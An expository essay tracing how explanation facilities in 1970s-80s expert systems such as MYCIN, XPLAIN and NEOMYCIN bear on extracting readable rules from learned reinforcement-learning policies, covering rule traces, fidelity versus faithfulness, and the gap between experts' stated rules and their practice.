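# What expert-system explanations teach about extracting readable rules from learned policies

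## What is an explanation facility, and what is a learned policy?

An expert system is a computer program that gives advice by applying rules supplied by human specialists. Researchers built many of them in the 1970s and 1980s for medicine, chemistry and other fields where skilled advice was scarce. Many had an explanation facility, the part of the program that answers a user's questions about its reasoning, usually by displaying the rules it has applied. A neural network can instead learn by trial and error to control a machine or play a game. The resulting learned policy may contain no rules that a person could read, so researchers derive readable rules from the network's behaviour and use them to check it. It is easier to draw conclusions from an expert system's rules than from these derived rules, because the expert system displays the rules it ran.

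### MYCIN's rules

MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University began building in the early 1970s, advised physicians on bacterial infections, at first mainly of the blood. Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1975), in *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program*, attributed much of the difficulty to timing. A specimen may show bacterial growth within 12 hours, but the laboratory needs another day or two to identify the organism, and the physician often has to choose drugs before then. MYCIN asked the physician a few dozen questions, worked out which organisms were plausible, and recommended drugs and doses. Its designers did not want a "black box", and they said the need for coherent explanations was perhaps their main reason for preferring symbolic rules to a purely statistical method.

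The program was a production system. *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes such a system as having three components: a set of production rules, a data base of facts, and a rule interpreter that decides which rules to try. A production rule is an if-then statement that links conditions to a conclusion or an action. Under MYCIN's Rule 009, for instance, if an organism is gram-negative (a dye test sorts most bacteria into gram-positive and gram-negative) and is a coccus, meaning round, then there is "strongly suggestive evidence", with a strength of 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*. MYCIN had some 200 rules in 1975 and about 400 in 1977, and eventually had about 500, according to van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System*.

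Each rule was a short piece of code in LISP, a programming language, and the program produced the English version from that same code. The designers built all the rules from a small set of basic functions, 60 in the 1977 version, and gave each function an English template with blanks. The program could then translate any rule built from those functions, including new ones.

The 0.8 in Rule 009 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Physicians were often unsure of their answers, so the conditions of a rule carried certainty factors too. For conditions joined by "and", MYCIN took the lowest factor and multiplied it by the rule's own. If the gram stain is certain and the round shape has a certainty of 0.6, Rule 009 supports *Neisseria* with a strength of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. A rule had no effect if the combined certainty of its conditions was 0.2 or less.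 When two rules supported the same conclusion with positive strengths X and Y, the program combined them as X + Y(1 − X), so each new piece of evidence closed part of the remaining distance to 1.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, a revision of the 1977 paper by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes an example of this sum. The physician had suggested *E. coli* with a certainty of 0.3, and three rules raised the total to 0.47, then 0.55, then 0.74. The formula implies that the rules contributed about 0.24, 0.15 and 0.42.

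Certainty factors look like probabilities, but MYCIN's builders did not treat them as such, and some factors combined how likely an organism was with how dangerous it would be to miss. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a later chapter on the method, concedes that the rules gave *Pseudomonas* extra weight in burned patients because it is an aggressive bacterium that resists most common antibiotics. A physician who read the factor could not tell how much of it reflected likelihood and how much reflected danger. Heckerman and Shortliffe, in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, later argued that belief networks, which rest on probability theory, overcome many limitations of the certainty-factor model.

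MYCIN chose its rules mainly by backward chaining, which starts from a question and looks for rules that could answer it. (Forward chaining starts from the known facts and applies the rules they satisfy.) To identify an organism, the interpreter retrieved every rule whose conclusion concerned identity and checked each rule's conditions. If a condition depended on an unknown fact, the interpreter made that fact a subgoal and retrieved the rules for it. If the rules could not establish the fact, the program asked the physician. For routine laboratory results, it asked first and used rules only if the physician did not know. It tried every relevant rule unless one settled the goal with certainty, because several weak pieces of evidence might add up or cancel out.

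This procedure made explanations easy to produce. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by MYCIN's builders, reports that every question the early program asked came from a rule it was evaluating. Edward Shortliffe had added a debugging command, RULE, that displayed the current rule in LISP. At the weekly meetings, the group realized that an English version would partly justify the question to the physician. Randall Davis then turned RULE into WHY and added a second command, HOW.

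### WHY, HOW and the history tree

The 1977 paper describes an exchange in which MYCIN has asked 14 questions about a patient with bacteria in the blood and has already recorded the organism as a gram-negative rod. Its 15th question is whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY instead of answering.

The program first prints how it interpreted the request, because "why" could mean several things. It then prints the goal, which is to determine the category of the organism, and Rule 037, with the conditions already established listed separately from the one still open. The established conditions are that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped, and facultative, meaning that it can grow with or without oxygen. The open condition is that the patient did not acquire the infection in hospital. If that also holds, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8)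 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*, and weak evidence (0.1) that it is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

The physician types WHY again, this time to ask why the category matters. The answer moves up one level, where MYCIN needs the category to determine the organism's identity. It prints Rule 003, which applies to cultures from a normally sterile source and gives evidence of 0.9 for members of the category that match the organism on certain properties.

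HOW works in the other direction. Each line of an answer is numbered, so the physician can type HOW 1.3 to ask how the program established that the organism is facultative. The reply cites Rule 027, which gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic. If the physician types HOW 1.1 to ask about the gram stain, the program replies "You said so" and refers to question 11.

To produce these answers, MYCIN only had to look up information in a record it built during the consultation, which Scott and colleagues called the history tree. Each node represents a goal and holds the question or rules MYCIN used to pursue it, along with the outcome of each rule. When a rule needed an unknown fact, MYCIN added a subgoal as a branch beneath the goal that the rule served. After the physician has answered question 15, the part of the tree used in the exchange looks like this:

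| Goal | How MYCIN pursued it | Goal above it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the organism | Question 7, then rules, including Rule 009 (failed) and Rule 003 (succeeded) | None in this part of the tree |
| Gram stain | Question 11 | Identity |
| Category | Rules, including Rule 037 (succeeded) | Identity, through Rule 003 |
| Acquired in hospital? | Question 15 | Category, through Rule 037 |

WHY moves up the tree from a goal to the one above it and prints the rule that links them, while HOW moves down the tree. (The published tree shows Rule 009 failing on its first condition, the gram stain, but the organism in the dialogue is gram-negative and meets that condition. The rule should fail on its second condition, a round shape, because the organism is a rod, so the drawing is probably schematic.) The tree also kept failed rules, so MYCIN could explain why it had not reached a conclusion. When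 asked why it had ruled out *Streptococcus*, it replied that Rule 033 could have supported that identity, but that it never tried the rule because the rule required a round organism and it had already recorded that this one was not round.

A rule trace is the record of which rules a program applied, and in what order, to reach a result. MYCIN's trace recorded the program's own computation, but the program could read only its rules, not the code of its interpreter. For each type of question, the programmers wrote a routine, called a "specialist", and built into it their own knowledge of how the interpreter worked. A statement such as "the rule was never tried" depended partly on that knowledge, so it could have been wrong if someone had changed the interpreter without updating the specialist. The text of Rule 037 was much less likely to be wrong in this way, because it was translated from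 the code that ran.

Tong reported in *An Explanation Facility for a Grammar Writing System* that almost all commercial shells (packages for building expert systems) adopted explanation from a trace. MYCIN's builders listed five reasons for wanting explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. They expected that people who saw reasonable steps in a few test cases would be more likely to trust the program on new ones. That trust is sensible if the steps are a good guide to how the program will handle those cases. The builders also came to see that a trace could be correct and still fail to explain.

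### A policy that balances a pole

A reinforcement-learning agent learns how to act without anyone writing rules for it. It acts, observes the result, receives a numerical score, and adjusts itself to score better. A standard exercise is the cart-pole task, in which the agent pushes a cart along a track to keep a pole standing on it from falling. A joint with no motor attaches the pole to the cart. The *Cart Pole* page in the documentation for Gymnasium, a software library of such exercises, describes the usual version.

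The state describes the situation at one moment. Here it is four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle, and the speed at which that angle is changing. The agent has two actions, pushing the cart left or right, always with the same force. After each action, or step, it receives a reward, which in this task is always 1. An attempt ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps.

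The return is the total reward the agent collects, usually with later rewards counted for less. For rewards r₁, r₂, r₃, …, the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly later rewards lose weight. With γ at 0.99, an agent's return is about 99 if it keeps the pole up for all 500 steps and about 18 if it drops the pole after 20. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy, a mapping from situations to actions, that makes the return high. Many methods also estimate a Q-value for each action in each state, which is the expected return if the agent takes that action and then follows its policy.

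For cart-pole, the policy can be a small neural network. The network multiplies the four input numbers by stored weights, adds the results, passes the sums through a simple curve and repeats the process in a second layer. It outputs two numbers, one for each push, and the agent takes the action with the larger number. With 64 units in the middle layer, the network has 450 adjustable numbers. Training starts them at random values and adjusts them slightly over many attempts to raise the return.

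If an operator could type WHY at this controller, the program could print a complete and accurate record of every multiplication and sum that led to the push. But no line in it would correspond to a statement such as "the pole is falling to the right, so push right". MYCIN could print a readable trace because specialists had put medical terms and judgments into its rules before the program ran. Training gives a network working weights but no such terms, so there are no rules to retrieve.

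### A trace and a second model

Researchers can train a simpler, readable model to copy the network's outputs, which is a form of distillation. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, did this with decision trees, which choose an action through a series of yes-or-no comparisons. In their version of cart-pole, the cart also had to move to the right. A network with one middle layer earned the maximum reward of 200, averaged over 100 attempts, and so did an extracted tree with just three nodes. One node makes a comparison and the other two name the actions, so the whole policy fits in one sentence: if a certain one of the four numbers is below a threshold, push one way, and otherwise the other.

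That sentence describes the tree, which is a separate controller from the network and has its own way of choosing. The equal scores show only that both keep the pole up, and they might do so with different pushes in many states.

A second experiment in the same paper shows how the two can differ. The task was a simplified game of Pong, in which a paddle at the bottom of the screen has to keep a ball in play. The network and an extracted tree of 31 nodes both played perfectly in the test runs. Bastani and colleagues then used a program that searches for logical counterexamples and found that, when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the tree can make the paddle swing back and forth and miss it. The original network did not have this flaw, but they said they had no way of knowing whether it had others.

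This was a good result for their purpose. They meant the tree as a replacement policy, a readable model that runs in place of the opaque agent, and they could repair it and prove that the repaired version never loses. But someone using the same tree as a surrogate, a readable model that describes an opaque agent still in operation, would have found a fault that the agent did not have. Even if they had found no faults in the tree, that would not have shown that the agent had none.

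MYCIN's trace recorded the program's own computation, whereas rules extracted from a network form a second model, and how closely that model resembles the network has to be shown. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) separates several questions that an auditor of a learned policy might want to answer: whether a log of states, actions and rewards is a true record of what ran, whether a set of rules summarises the policy, whether two policies act alike on new states, which rule produced a given decision, and why the agent made that decision. Evidence that answers one of these questions does not answer the others. In that paper, "trace" means the log of states and actions, which records what the agent did but not the kind of reasoning that MYCIN's history tree contained.

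Fidelity is the share of tested situations in which the rules and the agent choose the same action. A tree that chooses the same action as the network in 970 of 1,000 tested situations has a fidelity of 97 per cent.

Faithfulness is the degree to which the rules reflect what produces the agent's actions. Rules can have high fidelity without being faithful. If the pole's angle and the cart's velocity rise and fall together in the test runs, a rule about the angle will predict the actions of a network that responds to the velocity, until the two diverge.

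Coverage is the share of possible situations in which the rules give a specific answer that somebody has checked. Checking matters because a decision tree returns an action for any state. A good controller rarely lets the pole lean far, so its test runs contain few steep angles, and the tree's answers at those angles may be little more than guesses.

Misplaced trust is relying on a system in cases where it is wrong, because its explanation seems sound. For example, an operator might read the three-node tree, find it sensible, and so let the network take control of a pole that is already leaning steeply, though the tree may not describe how the network behaves in that situation.

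## Why did a correct rule trace often fail as an explanation?

MYCIN's rule traces began as a debugging aid, and they worked best for people who already knew the medicine and wanted to find a fault. Randall Davis extended this use in TEIRESIAS, a program that helped an expert correct MYCIN's rules. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) gives a complete example session. MYCIN had named *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* as likely organisms in a patient with bacteria in the blood. The expert objected to *Pseudomonas* and pointed out that MYCIN had missed *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and a type of *Proteus*.

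TEIRESIAS first displayed Rule 184, which had produced the wrong organism. That rule applies only if the organism's category is unknown. The expert said the rule was sound, but that MYCIN should have identified the category as Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS then displayed the two rules that could have established this and marked the condition on which each had failed. The expert agreed that both rules were correct and had rightly failed, so a rule had to be missing. After the expert typed one in, TEIRESIAS reran the case and all three errors disappeared. With the category known, Rule 184 no longer applied, and another rule could use the category to suggest *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*.

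Davis had created the fault by deleting an existing rule, and he is listed in the log as the expert, so the session shows how the method works but not how often it succeeds. He thought the method was best suited to the later stages of building a system, when a fault may be caused by one or a few missing rules. TEIRESIAS could show which rules had applied, but at each step the expert had to judge from his own knowledge whether a rule was medically right.

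TEIRESIAS prompted users for a reason whenever they added a rule, because MYCIN's experts had sometimes been astonished by an old rule that seemed to make little sense. For one new rule, the stored reason was that MYCIN had not concluded the category when it could have, and this omission let Rule 184 go wrong. That reason explains why someone added the rule but gives no medical grounds for believing it.

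### What students could not learn from the rules

William Clancey, who joined the MYCIN project in 1975, tried its rules on people who did not already know the medicine. His tutoring program GUIDON, running by early 1979, took medical students through cases that MYCIN had solved. It had about 200 teaching rules of its own and compared each student's guesses with MYCIN's rules and conclusions.

Clancey (1986), in *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, describes one exchange as pivotal for him. A student suggested the bacterium *Neisseria meningitidis* for a 34-year-old patient and gave the patient's age as evidence. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for that organism. MYCIN did have a rule linking ages between 15 and 55 to *Neisseria*, but it had not yet established the rule's other conditions, so it had drawn no conclusion. GUIDON treated the missing conclusion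 as the student's mistake. Its reply matched the state of MYCIN's reasoning but taught the student something false about medicine.

GUIDON could not avoid this error because nothing in a rule showed which condition was the evidence and which conditions only controlled when the rule applied. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, illustrates the problem with Rule 535, which has five conditions:

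1. The infection is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is older than 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

If all five conditions hold, there is some evidence for *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (0.3) and *E. coli* (0.2). The first three set the context. The fourth, that the patient is over 17, stops MYCIN from asking whether a child is an alcoholic, and it works only because it comes before the fifth, which tests for alcoholism. The medical link is between alcoholism and the organisms. A trace prints all five conditions in the same form, so a student could reasonably conclude that being over 17 is a risk factor for this kind of meningitis.

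The order of the rules was misleading in a different way. The person who wrote a rule usually had a reason for the order of its conditions, but nobody chose the order in which MYCIN tried the rules for a goal. MYCIN tried them by number, and the numbers reflected when people had entered them. In one consultation it asked about neurosurgery, crowded living conditions, alcoholism, hospital infection, two throat and ear infections, removal of the spleen, and burns. The questions about alcoholism and the spleen concerned the same organism, but three others came between them. If a physician asked why alcoholism came before steroids, the true answer was that Rule 535 comes before Rule 543. A student might look for a diagnostic method in that sequence, but it didn't follow one.

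Even a rule with a single condition could be hard to understand. Clancey's standard example was the tetracycline rule: if the patient is less than 8 years old, do not prescribe tetracycline. He knew what all the words meant, but in April 1975 he wrote an essay asking why the rule was so difficult to understand. The rule exists because the drug binds to the minerals in growing bones and teeth and permanently discolours the teeth, which people do not want. MYCIN could apply the rule correctly without this reasoning, so the people who wrote the rule left it out.

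A physician needs to know the reason for a rule to judge when to break it. The rule against giving tetracycline to young children protects the colour of their teeth. A physician who knows this can decide to prescribe it anyway if it is the only drug available and the infection could kill the child. The reason would also help someone check the age limit, which is 8 in Clancey's 1983 text but 7 in his later accounts.

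### Strategy, structure and support

After studying MYCIN's rules, Clancey concluded that they left out three kinds of knowledge. Strategy is the plan that determines when to consider a rule. Structure is the way facts and diagnoses are grouped so that a general plan can be used to find the relevant rules. Support is the reason a rule is right.

He worked through all three for Rule 543, the steroids rule. If a patient has bacterial meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available, and the patient is taking corticosteroids, the rule gives some evidence for *E. coli*, *Klebsiella* and *Pseudomonas*. The table lists what is missing from this rule and from the tetracycline rule.

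| Missing knowledge | Tetracycline rule | Steroids rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | When choosing a drug, check for reasons not to give it | Look for factors that widen the range of possible causes |
| Structure | Age is one of several patient factors that can rule out a drug | Steroid use is one way a patient's defences can be weakened; the three organisms belong to a group that is an unusual cause of this disease |
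| Support | The drug discolours growing teeth | Steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause infection |

MYCIN stored some of this indirectly, in the order of conditions and the choice of categories, but its explanation facility could not retrieve it. The rules never stated that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

Clancey's transcript of a WHY exchange shows that answers could report MYCIN's reasoning accurately without justifying it. MYCIN asks whether the patient is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weak defences against infection. The user types WHY three times and gets three rules. If the patient is not a compromised host, then the patient is not immunosuppressed. If the patient is not immunosuppressed, then the patient has not received steroids. Under Rule 543, steroids are evidence for certain organisms. The first two rules run backwards,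 from healthy defences to the absence of steroids, because that order could save MYCIN a question. Users who did not know that steroids suppress the immune system would have had to work it out for themselves.

Adding the missing reasons raises the problem of where to stop. Someone could say that the teeth discolour because the drug binds to them, then explain the binding by chemistry, and so on. Clancey argued that an explanation satisfies people when it reaches an idea they already have, which often means moving to a more general statement. For example, MYCIN's Rule 500 is a table of certainty factors for four kinds of meningitis at five levels of protein in the spinal fluid. An expert summarized the table by saying that a low level made him think of a virus and a high level made him think of bacteria, fungi or tuberculosis. His summary rested on the simpler idea that infection in the membranes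 around the brain stimulates protein production.

But an explanation can satisfy people and still be wrong. Medical students had long learned that bacteria "eat" glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Research later discredited this explanation, though low glucose remained a useful sign. Clancey was willing to keep the explanation as a memory aid, but it would be a poor guide for someone deciding whether to trust a rule in a new situation.

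His best evidence that accurate reasons matter comes from cases the rules did not cover. Unusual winds once carried the fungus *Coccidioides* to the San Francisco Bay Area, where it caused meningitis in people who had not travelled to the San Joaquin Valley, the usual place to catch it. Physicians who knew how the disease spreads could explain these cases, because only the route of exposure had changed. MYCIN lacked this knowledge, so it could not have inferred the diagnosis.

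### The Digitalis Advisor and XPLAIN

William Swartout reached a similar conclusion at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) while working on a different kind of program, the Digitalis Therapy Advisor. It recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is difficult to prescribe because a helpful dose is close to a poisonous one and some patients are unusually sensitive to it. An early version of the program generated explanations by translating its code, and a record of the steps it had run, into English.

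In informal trials in the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows use the program and put their questions to him aloud. He did not formally analyse the transcripts. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) groups the questions into three types. Some users asked how the program calculated something, which it could explain. Others asked why a step was reasonable, such as why the dose should be reduced temporarily. The program could not answer that, so Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. The third type came from users who did not understand the program's own questions. One did not know whether kidney function that was abnormal but unchanging counted as "stable".

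Swartout compared the program to a cook who can bake a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder. The programmers had needed medical reasons to write the code, but the code ran without those reasons. It also contained steps with no medical meaning. When a patient had myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid, the program reported that it had added the disease to one list, removed it from another, set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67, and added the disease to a third list. The list changes were record-keeping, and only the factor affected the dose. The report never made it plain to a physician that the dose would go down.

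Swartout's remedy was to have a computer write the program and record how it did so. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) describes a system with two stores of knowledge. The domain model holds facts, such as what a low potassium level does to the heart. The domain principles hold general methods, such as how to allow for a factor that makes a drug more dangerous. An automatic programmer starts from the goal "administer digitalis" and repeatedly breaks it into smaller goals until it reaches operations a computer can carry out. It saves the resulting tree of goals and the facts and principles it used at each point.

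One of the smaller goals is to anticipate digitalis poisoning. Under the principle for this goal, the program should reduce the dose if the patient has any finding that can cause a dangerous change that too much digitalis can also cause. In the domain model, high calcium and low potassium both match. Like digitalis, each makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic and often fatal rhythm. The automatic programmer therefore writes one piece of code for calcium and another for potassium.

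When asked why it wanted a patient's calcium level, the earlier advisor replied only that it was checking for sensitivity due to calcium, as part of beginning therapy. The new version could retrieve the facts that had led to the code. When asked about potassium, it explained the shared danger and said it would reduce the dose if the level was low. When the user then asked about calcium, it gave a shorter answer that pointed out the similarity. It could still describe the calculation. In one example, a calcium level of 13 was above the threshold of 11, so it multiplied the dose of 0.25 by 0.8 to get 0.20.

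Writing down the reasons also exposed a mistake. The earlier advisor treated myxedema as a sensitivity, like high calcium. Under the new principle, a factor counted as a sensitivity only if its effect added to the drug's in the right way, and myxedema did not qualify. Swartout returned to the medical literature and found that the disease slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up in the body, rather than making patients more sensitive to it. The program should therefore have allowed for myxedema when calculating how fast the drug leaves the body. The old trace had accurately reported a reduction to 0.67, but this had not helped anyone notice that the reason for the reduction was wrong.

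This is one case, found by the system's designer, but it is stronger evidence for recording reasons than the smoother wording of the new explanations. XPLAIN had rewritten major parts of the advisor, but not the calculation of how the drug leaves the body, which is where myxedema belonged. It also could not explain the test that myxedema had failed, because Swartout had assumed that such tests would interest programmers more than physicians. He later decided this was not entirely correct, since whether two effects add up is a medical question. The record could show only that the code followed from the facts and principles people had entered. If one of those facts was false, XPLAIN would still use it in a justification.

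### Rebuilding the program

Clancey's remedy was NEOMYCIN, a reworking of MYCIN he began with Reed Letsinger around 1980. It separated medical facts from the procedure for making a diagnosis. To find a procedure worth teaching, they recorded interviews and classes with Tim Beckett, a physician known at Stanford as a good teacher. Beckett often gave advice without medical terms, such as to ask general questions early and avoid "leaving out the important things on top".

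NEOMYCIN expressed this kind of advice in metarules, which are rules about how to use other rules. In 1986 Clancey counted 75 of them, grouped into 29 tasks. One metarule was to pursue unusual causes if there were any. When the program was considering bacterial meningitis, it looked up the unusual causes of that disease and investigated them in turn. Because the metarules determined which questions the program asked, it could answer WHY by describing its strategy. It left out steps that would not interest the user and mentioned a task mainly when its focus shifted, for instance from a list of possible diseases to one of them.

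Explanations of strategy and structure improved, but explanations of support did not. Clancey concentrated on the first two partly because they seemed more limited, and he called support explanations a "bottomless pit". Some strategy also remained hidden. The program compared diseases at the same level before considering their subtypes, but this preference was implicit in the order of the metarules, which gave no reason for it. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* also observes that translating the metarules into English was not enough, because they were too general to explain a particular question until the program filled in the medical details.

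Clancey and his colleagues also had to spend many hours with the people who had written MYCIN's rules, working out what each condition was for. A later group might not have had access to those people.

Jerold Wallis and Edward Shortliffe (1982), in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, note that MYCIN recommended a pair of drugs for serious *Pseudomonas* infections without mentioning that the two work better together. Their prototype stored chains of causes, with scores for each concept's complexity and importance. It used these scores and the user's stated level of expertise to choose which links to mention. A user with a low rating who asked how overactive parathyroid glands cause kidney stones would be told that the glands raise calcium in the blood, which causes the stones. If the user asked for more, the explanation also covered the breakdown of bone and the rise of calcium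 in the urine. The builders had to assign the scores by hand, and they also wrote short passages to cover steps they had chosen not to break down further.

In the mid-1980s, Swartout, Robert Neches and Johanna Moore extended XPLAIN's approach into a broader framework called Explainable Expert Systems. It stored definitions of terms separately from facts and methods and, like XPLAIN, kept a record of how the program was built. Moore later added a planner that recorded how it had constructed an explanation, so that it could try a different one if the user did not understand. This improved the conversation, but developers still had to build the expert system within the framework from the start.

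NEOMYCIN, XPLAIN and Explainable Expert Systems all improved explanations by changing how the program was built, so none of them could simply be added to a finished program. Swartout considered the reverse, analysing existing code to recover the principles behind it. He thought this would be harder, because the analysis would require about as much medical knowledge as XPLAIN did and would still involve guesswork, since the same code could have been written for different reasons. Anyone who extracts rules from a trained neural network faces at least this difficulty.

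### Explanations made separately from the reasoning

In 1992, Michael Wick and William Thompson argued that traces suited the people who maintain an expert system, but that its users often needed an account that reorganized the reasoning and brought in additional knowledge. Their alternative, which they called reconstructive explanation, used a program that took the expert system's conclusion and information about the case, then drew on a separate body of knowledge to build a path from the information to the conclusion. The resulting explanation could leave out dead ends and bookkeeping and present the evidence in an order that made sense to a person. Wick and Thompson could also adjust how closely it had to follow the original reasoning.

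Clancey had already written a small program along these lines. It restated the data in MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the general course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. Its explanation for the alcoholism rule was the kind a student wants: alcoholics can breathe organisms from the mouth and throat into their lungs, and their defences are weaker. But MYCIN had not used any account of how the organism travelled, so the explanation described the medicine behind the rule, not how MYCIN reached its conclusion.

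That distinction is harmless as long as the rule and the medicine agree, but in the myxedema error they did not. Suppose the old Digitalis Advisor had included a well-informed reconstructive explainer. If a physician had asked why the dose was lower for a patient with myxedema, the explainer might have answered that the kidneys remove the drug more slowly in such patients. This is true and would reassure the physician, but the program had reduced the dose for another reason, by a fixed factor that might be wrong for the patient. Greater medical knowledge could have made the explainer's answer more convincing and the fault harder to notice.

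Swartout had considered a milder version of the same trade-off, which he called telling "white lies". An early version of the Digitalis Advisor cut the dose by a fixed percentage when potassium fell below a threshold. A later version cut it more the further the level fell. He suggested that a program might describe the old method first, because it was easier to understand, and then explain the difference. Without the second step, the explanation would mislead users into expecting the same reduction for a slight shortage of potassium as for a severe one.

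A trace can be faithful without giving the user a reason for the result. A reconstructed explanation can supply a good reason, but one that played no part in producing the result. XPLAIN came closest to giving reasons that were both good and faithful, because it displayed the same reasons it had used to generate the code.

### Clancey's revision of 1993

Ten years after his analysis, Clancey no longer thought that even a recorded reason could show a rule to be correct. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls labelling a printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". A more accurate label, he wrote, would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know." He had treated the rules as knowledge handed down by experts, and their support as objective documentation of why they were right. But the team had been building a model of medical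 practice, and had created new concepts along the way.

He therefore proposed to call a justification a design rationale, an account of why people built a model in a certain way. People could produce many arguments for or against a rule as circumstances changed, so a useful rationale should explain what had gone wrong when people used the previous version. He still thought the division into strategy, structure and support held up, but he no longer thought that filling in all three would settle whether a rule was true.

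He also warned that spelling out more of the reasoning could make a program less flexible. NEOMYCIN had a metarule to ask general questions first. Its designers could have replaced it with the exact conditions under which asking them first made sense, such as when the physician was in a hurry and the finding was rare. But the program would then have needed information on how rare each finding was and whether the physician was in a hurry, and it would no longer have asked general questions in other situations where they might have helped.

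The note that TEIRESIAS stored with its new rule looks better by this later standard than it did at first. It recorded the author, the date, the patient whose case had gone wrong and the error that the rule was meant to correct, so a later reader would have known where to begin testing the rule. But it still contained no medical reason for the rule, which the reader would have needed to judge whether it suited other patients.

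Clancey's idea of how to teach with an expert system changed in the same way. He wrote that if he had held these views in 1975, he would have given MYCIN itself to medical students before building GUIDON. He would have shown them what it could do, then challenged them to find new cases in the clinic on which it failed and to explain why.

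## Why did the written rules part from what experts did?

Clancey wanted students to look for cases on which MYCIN failed. People who maintained expert systems in daily use met such cases whether or not they looked for them. Many of the failures came from drift, a gap between the written rules and the practice they should record. The gap may exist from the day someone writes a rule, because experts describe their work differently from how they do it, or it may open later, because the work changes and the rules don't. Updating the rules is enough if the work has changed, but it won't help much if the experts' new descriptions are as inaccurate as the old ones. The user sees only that the program got a case wrong, and can't tell which has happened.

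### A thyroid system that kept growing

GARVAN-ES1, from the Garvan Institute in Sydney, interpreted thyroid hormone tests and added a clinical comment to the laboratory's report to help the patient's general practitioner. Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, notes that it was one of the first four medical expert systems to reach routine use, and that its builders maintained it continuously from 1984 until at least 1989. Gaines and Compton, in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases*, report that it produced about 6,000 interpretations a year and had some 650 rules covering 60 diagnoses.

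The system is a good place to look for a gap between written rules and expert practice that existed from the start, because its setting changed little. It processed results from one laboratory unit, which stayed the same for the life of the project, according to Menzies (1996) in *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition*. Maintenance work should have declined if the experts' first rules were nearly right, but simple rules grew long and confusing over years of patching, and the maintainers kept finding major conceptual errors. The size of the rule base over time fits a straight line about as well as a curve that slowly flattens, and the program went out of service before enough data could show which was correct.

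According to Compton and Jansen (1990), in *Diabetes expert systems*, experts "never report on how they reach a decision". When asked about a decision, they justify it as correct, and the justification varies with the context. It is accurate and good enough in that context, but the difficulty starts when someone stores it as a general rule.

Suppose a colleague asks a physician why she reported an underactive thyroid rather than a normal one. She points to the high level of TSH, the hormone that stimulates the thyroid. That answers the question because it separates the two possibilities her colleague had in mind. But the general rule "high TSH means an underactive thyroid" will be wrong for some patients who are recovering from another illness. The physician would not have made that mistake, but she didn't mention the possibility of another illness because nobody had raised it.

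Experts may not even recognise their own rules later. Menzies describes a study by Mildred Shaw in which geologists wrote down what they knew about the same subject, then reviewed their own and one another's versions twelve weeks later. One expert understood only about three-fifths of her own version. She understood 31.2 per cent of one colleague's version and agreed with 8.3 per cent of it. The study was small, so the exact percentages matter less than the fact that an expert could lose track of her own account in three months.

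D'Agapeyeff was more hopeful in *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems*. He thought that experts would state their rules readily if someone kept prompting them while they worked on a real problem. His company sold tools for building expert systems, and he drew on some 2,000 sets of rules that it or its customers had built. In one early trial, 18 general practitioners spent a weekend writing down how they diagnosed four routine conditions. They agreed on draft rules, though these were far from complete. D'Agapeyeff admitted that most of his evidence was anecdotal, and he had a commercial interest in the conclusion.

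But he agreed with Compton and Jansen that the methods people write up can be rationalisations after the fact. One of his examples is a financial institution's program for handling the estates of people who had died. The law required fewer formalities for estates worth less than £5,000. A conventional program would apply that limit exactly, whereas an expert might treat an estate of £5,200 like one just under the limit. Someone who wrote down the official rule would have misdescribed the expert's practice, even though the rule stated the law correctly.

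### What people can report about their decisions

Psychologists were arguing over the same problem. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a review that included several experiments of their own. In one of them, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked about it directly.

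Nisbett and Wilson also discussed an older experiment by Norman Maier. He asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other. When people got stuck, Maier set one cord swinging as if by accident. Many then quickly found the solution, which was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum, but fewer than a third of them credited the hint. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. When asked for a reason, people offer a plausible theory of what would lead someone to such a judgment, and an onlooker could often have offered the same one.

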